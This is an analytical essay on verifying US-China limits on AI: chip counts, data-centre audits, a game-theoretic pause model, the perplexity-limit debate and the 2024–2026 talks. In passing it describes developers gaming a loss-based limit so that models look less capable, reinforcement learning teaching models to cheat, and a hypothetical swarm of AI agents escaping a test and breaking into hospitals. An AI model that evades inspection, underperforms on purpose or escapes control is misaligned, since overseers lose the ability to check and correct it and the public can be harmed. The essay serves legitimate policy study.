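The most important difference between AI and earlier weapons is that a superintelligent system might act against the country that built it. A country with too many missiles has wasted money and perhaps frightened its neighbours, but the missiles do not choose their own targets. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is less like an arms race than like a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone might get across by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints could send them all into the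 water.

The closest earlier parallel to the problem of controlling AI is the question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which was much easier to answer. It concerned a single reaction governed by known physics, and a few people could work out the answer in advance. No comparable calculation can show that a future AI system will stay under control. The scientists also had to be right about only one kind of explosion, whereas AI developers keep releasing new systems, each of which could fail in a new way. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments have come to treat nuclear deterrence as if it will always work because it has worked so far, and that apparent success in controlling early AI could lead to the same complacency.

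## What makes a limit on arms hold, and whether AI can be inspected

Two governments can both want a limit, because an unsafe race would hurt them both, and still fail to agree on one. Each needs verification, a way to check that the other is complying. Rivals have rarely managed to verify limits, even on weapons that are much easier to count than AI models.

### Why arms control is rare

Rivals in an arms race often spend heavily and end up no stronger relative to each other than when they began. Both would gain by agreeing to spend less, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find it incomplete to explain this, as is usual, by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Since a state could end that fear by letting foreign inspectors look wherever they liked, Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse to do so.

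States may resist arms inspections because inspectors can see more than weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that both concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing these visits. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and their suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

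An inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns. For example, cheating might stop being worthwhile only if inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If any access that gives them more than a 40 per cent chance would also show them how to cripple the inspected country's defences, no level of access will work. A better method of inspection might raise that 40 per cent limit to 70 per cent, and access that gives inspectors a 60 to 70 per cent chance of catching cheating would then work.

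In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed whether a country was cheating and nothing else. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn of a violation at once and could respond as quickly as if it had never signed.

The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a battleship, but the chips inside it, like the aircraft factories, can be switched from civilian to military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023)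 describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

Arms control faces obstacles besides inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points to a lack of alarm, since nothing has recently persuaded Washington, Beijing or Moscow that failing to agree could be catastrophic. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have let their supporters pursue several aims at once, including an advantage over the other side. Good relations do not seem essential, since countries have made arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to War on the Rocks.

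### Four attempts to limit weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors could go wherever they needed to. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and its opposition blocked the plan.

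The trade-off was severe because inspectors would have travelled widely in the secretive Soviet Union, and the United States could already bomb whatever they found. But Stalin was also determined to have a bomb, and might have refused even harmless inspections. Americans worried about inspections too. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA said that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

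The missile agreements of 1972 avoided the problem because neither side had to admit inspectors. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against them. Satellites could detect silos and radars, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellite surveillance.

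Checking arms treaties by satellite worked reasonably well. In 1983 the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, though Moscow took six years to admit the violation. The bigger problem was that negotiators had limited only what satellites could count. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so both countries put several on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

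The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. These were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States at first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The negotiators settled for much narrower access. At a Soviet plant that also made permitted missiles, the Americans installed a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

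Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019, partly because the treaty had never bound China. The inspections worked while they lasted, but they could not protect the treaty after they ended or bring China into it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

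This case does not fit Coe and Vaynman's theory perfectly, because the theory implies that states will not make a deal they cannot check. The United States signed because it had already given up germ weapons and thought they had little military value. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspectors could expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats, an objection AI companies could also raise.

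### What inspectors could check in AI

The AI Futures Project has sketched a pause with inspections, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. By December 2026 no two countries had tried anything like this.

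#### Declared chips

Inspectors could compare a country's list of AI chips with manufacturers' sales records and with the serial numbers found on site. Few companies make advanced chips or the memory that goes with them, so a large discrepancy should show up. Inspectors could still miss smuggled chips and chips that a Chinese factory left out of its records.

A fairly small omission could matter, because 10,000 Nvidia H100s could reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which a real training run might achieve. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 14 megawatts, a twentieth of the estimate for the Horinger data centre.

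Inspectors could start counting chips with existing methods. Nvidia has also built optional software that estimates a chip's location. But a government could switch it off, and most chips now in use have no tamper-proof way to report where they are.

#### Data-centre audits

Satellites can find a large site but, as with Horinger, give only a rough idea of its computing power. Inspectors inside the site could count the chips, seal the connections between them and measure their electricity use. This would show whether a declared site matched its description, but inspectors would still have to find any undeclared sites.

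Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Training used to look different from serving customers because it kept thousands of chips in constant communication. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model spends much of its time attempting problems and having its answers scored. On a power meter, this can look much like answering customers' questions.

An inspector who read the computations directly could tell whether a cluster was doing banned work, but might also see customers' data or steal the model. A detailed floor plan would help saboteurs. A sealed device modelled on the INF sensor might avoid these risks by reporting only whether banned work is taking place. Seals, cameras and meters are ready to use, since nuclear inspectors have relied on them for decades, but no one has yet shown that a device can reliably classify AI work in a data centre whose owner is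 trying to fool it.

#### Records of training runs

A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, so that any later changes would be obvious. Inspectors would then pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on trusted chips and check whether they got the same result.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the stretches of a training run. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of the stretches and inspectors repeated 300 of them, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Such checks could expose a run that was bigger than declared or used forbidden data, but they would miss any run on chips that inspectors did not know about.

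This is the least ready of the technical methods. Researchers have tested versions of it on a small scale. But identical runs can differ slightly because of rounding, and a cheat could hide changes within the permitted error. Inspectors would also need access to a company's most valuable secrets, or a trusted machine that could check them without revealing them.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee can report a secret project that meters would miss, or explain that an innocent-looking run has a forbidden purpose. But a large programme can hide its scale for years, because fear and loyalty affect everyone in it at once. If 200 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that somebody did. Yet the Soviet germ programme employed far more people and kept its scale hidden for about 15 years.

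California protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But telling foreign inspectors about a secret national programme could count as espionage in either the United States or China. An agreement would need to legalise such reports, and a Chinese engineer might still not dare to make one.

Because the methods have different blind spots, they are more useful together. Four independent checks that each had only a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation in time would together have a 34 per cent chance. Even a chance that low could be enough to deter cheating.

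### How computing power shortens an agreement

Gan models a pause in capability research between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Either side could secretly resume the research, which is called a breakout. He assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because the follower makes about four fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a response window of 12 months in which to discover a breakout by the follower and resume its own work.

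In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it and leaves the other with 0.6. He then reasons as follows:

1. A country that breaks out gets 1 if the other side finds out in time, because the race resumes, and 3.2 if it does not. The average falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when the chance of discovery is about 32 per cent.
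2. If monitoring produces *m* discoveries per month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. This reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause over a race, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056.
4. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

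The window shrinks even if both countries keep their promises, because chips accumulate during the pause. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months, so a country that breaks out late has far more of it to do the same amount of catching up.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
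| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, the agreement's benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed. By comparison, Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
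|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the leader's amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

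Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. A cap on chips would address the cause directly, because the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. But it would also leave fewer chips for hospitals, businesses and other AI users.

The last row suggests that an agreement might be easier to sustain while the United States has a clear lead than if China closes the gap in computing power, because a near-equal rival leaves little time to respond. This gives some support to the view that America should negotiate from strength, though the follower also has to find the terms worth accepting. If Gan gives the leader 60 per cent of the control that comes from a contested race instead of half, the follower has more reason to cheat and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

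The dates mean little because Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of some of them. The standard of deterrence is also low, since a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time at the required level of monitoring. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of discovery at the start would need monitoring that cost about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

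In the example, the follower also counts as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause without responding would still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field. The shrinking window therefore matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

The agreement depends on the threat that the other country will start racing again if it discovers a breakout. In Gan's main example, a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. At the 80 per cent risk from his own simulation of a race, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. It becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. The risk of a large shared loss gives both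 countries a reason to pause, but it can also make them unwilling to punish cheating. Another penalty, such as trade sanctions, might therefore work better than a threat to race.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman think inspection budgets are usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and that the exposure of secrets prevents agreements. If they are right about AI, designing inspections to reveal less would do more to prolong a pause than giving inspectors more money, which would do little.

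### What to limit

Negotiators also have to decide what to count. Existing AI laws mostly count the operations in a training run, which inspectors could estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. But as algorithms improve, developers can train steadily stronger models while staying under a fixed threshold.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare the models they train by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

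A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (roughly, "OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity"), reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

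On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a movable limit can still hold a company back if somebody else decides when it moves. In Pachocki's version, however, each laboratory would make its own commitment.

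Perplexity does have advantages as a limit. It reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, which is why a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than computing power alone. Developers can follow the loss during pretraining and stop when they reach the limit. An inspector could also run a secret test on a sealed machine and take away a single number, much as the INF sensor gave a simple answer about each missile.

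Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. One objection is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

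Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer under a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, pretrain the model without the kind of text inspectors use for testing, then add that knowledge later. Even honest comparisons need care, because the figures depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI measured its published results on private code that its competitors do not have.

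His other objection is that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, much as the missile agreements of 1972 shifted competition to warheads by limiting only launchers. Competition in reinforcement learning may be worse, because rewarding a model for results is one way it learns to cheat, and because inspectors would find this stage of training harder to tell from ordinary use.

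These objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against using it alongside other limits. Chip counts could show where large training runs were possible, and tests of finished models could reveal abilities that the loss had missed. A developer would then have to evade several measures at once. The developer could still hide a finished model altogether, so the chip count would matter most.

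The exchange also bears on the trade-off between transparency and security. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. Both companies accepted that exposure for this one number. The American and Chinese governments have not made the same decision about each other, but some of the information is already public. Anyone can measure the loss of a Chinese model if its developer has released the pretrained version, but not the loss of a stronger model that the developer has kept private.

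## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials also described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. None of this is legally binding or restricts what developers may build, so there are no limits yet for inspectors to verify.

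### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping called for them at a summit in California. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's account was also polite, but it objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Chip controls have therefore been a source of friction since these talks began.

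In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. China's science ministry and internet regulator took part, but the foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised discussion of risk.

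On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never said this before. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting, though the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that China put it in the last sentence of the main text. Earlier reports had suggested that the United States was pressing a reluctant China to agree.

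The Lima statement is a pair of matching declarations, not a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement is also narrow, since AI could still detect an incoming attack, choose targets and recommend a launch, provided a person made the decision. The two presidents added that their armed forces should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which does not define the phrase.

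### Beijing, May 2026

The talks lost momentum after Trump returned to office. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so that they could repair their software. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

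Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Two days after the White House published it, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

American officials gave their confirmation in television interviews, which Geopolitechs quotes. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but said they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. The Chinese announcement covered developing and governing AI only in general terms, and did not mention a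 protocol or non-state actors.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. That assessment covers the whole summit, but it fits Geopolitechs' view that China treats AI talks as part of managing the wider relationship. Beijing may still have a real interest in safety.

### Washington, September 2026

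Shortly before the next summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against expecting the two leaders to slow AI development, but also against ruling out any progress. That was about right, since Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced a regular dialogue and an incident channel but no limit on development.

Both governments published these results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical apart from two details:

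| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. This difference matters little in itself, but it is more revealing than the difference in dates and is a reason for caution when only American officials have described what China accepted.

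A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The incident channel could prevent such a misunderstanding. For example, if a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospital computers, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and technical details could help China stop it.

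Neither government has said publicly which incidents would require a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government would also have reasons to stay silent, because a warning could reveal what its models can do and how a developer lost control of one. The channel is therefore likely to be most useful once an accident is too visible to hide.

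China's foreign ministry also said the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This was a promise to sign, and the memorandum covers military crises in general, not just those involving AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as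 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
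- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The other two might not, because they apply only to "major" actions, and Bessent did not define "major". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

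The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, but it is weaker in two respects. Both governments put the Lima statement in their official accounts, whereas Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview. The Lima statement also called for human "control", while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", and an officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour could meet this description without being in control.

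BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not define them. The phrase may refer to the military understanding, which Reuters describes as requiring human involvement and other safeguards. It probably does not refer to limits on building more capable models, since Trump warned about regulation at the same meeting. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so they may not have discussed systems that far exceed human ability.

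It is unclear whether the official dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. The presidents discussed AI two days later, but their conversation was not the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had promised. The Reuters report on his interview mentions no separate session.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and does not mention any plans for an AI agreement there.

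### New restrictions in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on the day the two presidents met.

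The United States and eight partners also agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, does not name the partners, describe any penalties, or suggest that members accepted limits on their own AI development.

Washington had already restricted access to a model as well as to chips. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but only approved American users could have access to Mythos, the model that helped restart talks with China.

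### Do export controls help or hurt cooperation?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls preserve an American lead and make Chinese competition less dangerous. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Some evidence suggests the new rule could slow Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips. The rule requires licences but does not ban all such access, so the delay could be shorter.

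A large gap in computing power might also make an agreement easier to sustain, as Gan's model of a pause suggested, if China found the terms worth accepting. Controls could also give Washington something to trade. China objected to American restrictions in Geneva and again on 6 November 2026, when it expressed "serious concern" about recent measures in a call with Bessent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). But this leverage is useful only if the United States is willing to relax some controls in return for something. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls but wants to keep them out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep them out, and they reject any trade of better chips for Chinese limits on open models.

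The case against controls is that they make safety proposals look like another attempt to hold China back. The safety agreements McGuire himself proposes would probably constrain Chinese AI development, with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official who had just lost access to rented chips could reasonably suspect that such an agreement was mainly meant to protect the American lead.

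Export controls may also provide less leverage over time. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the leverage could last for some time, but each restriction gives China another reason to stop depending on American chips.

McGuire argues that even tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety, and events in November partly support him. Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department acted, and the two sides still reached an understanding on military AI. But that understanding required little of either country. It is much harder to know whether Beijing would accept inspections or a limit on its best models while Washington was restricting its access to chips.

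### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposes a way to make progress without a treaty, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate AI at home for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks between them would aim to help both build safer systems and to show each what the other was doing about the risks.

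Sheehan thinks the most useful thing to share would be ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Sharing these tests is risky because learning how to test for an ability can help a developer build it. He would favour techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

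He also thinks American officials could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, though he does not want the United States to copy Chinese controls on speech. He says that China has built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. Although this is his judgement rather than a measurement, it is some evidence against the claim that any serious regulation would make a country lose its place in the race.

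Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. American officials could not simply accept a Chinese assurance that developers were testing for a particular danger, but they could learn from detailed discussion whether their counterparts understood the danger and had worked on safeguards. Without such information, he argues, each side's leaders will assume the other is racing recklessly.

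In the trust game described earlier, pausing is a country's best choice if its confidence in its rival's restraint is above 27 per cent. A dialogue that raised that confidence from 20 to 35 per cent would therefore lead it to pause, though in a prisoner's dilemma the same increase would make no difference. Talks could also lower confidence if they revealed that the other side had done very little.

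Another weakness of parallel action is that each country may ignore how its safety measures benefit the other. Suppose a measure costs the country adopting it $15 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected damage in each country. Neither would adopt it alone, because it would pay $15 billion to save $10 billion. If both adopted it, each would pay $15 billion and save $20 billion. An agreement that made each country's action depend on the other's could achieve that gain, but Sheehan's approach leaves such agreements for later.

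The approach also depends on what each government does at home. In late 2026, federal testing of American models was still voluntary, and Chinese law focused mainly on public services and content. Officials could share good tests without either country requiring its developers to use them.

Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, but he thinks mutually binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably impossible for now. MacCarthy and Schonander aim even lower, advising against seeking shared norms, let alone a treaty. The Tsinghua scholar likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on testing, terminology and incidents. Paul Triolo is more ambitious and wants the two governments to define red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and military escalation. The September incident channel is part of the crisis system he has in mind, but it did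 not include red lines.

Bessent's plan for the dialogue closely resembles Sheehan's proposal, except that it does not clearly separate AI from trade. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent handles both subjects for the United States. Sheehan warns that safety promises made as concessions will be half-hearted, and he would walk away if China wanted to discuss only chips. The subjects will be hard to keep apart while the same officials are negotiating tariffs, and a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks even if neither country's position on AI had changed.
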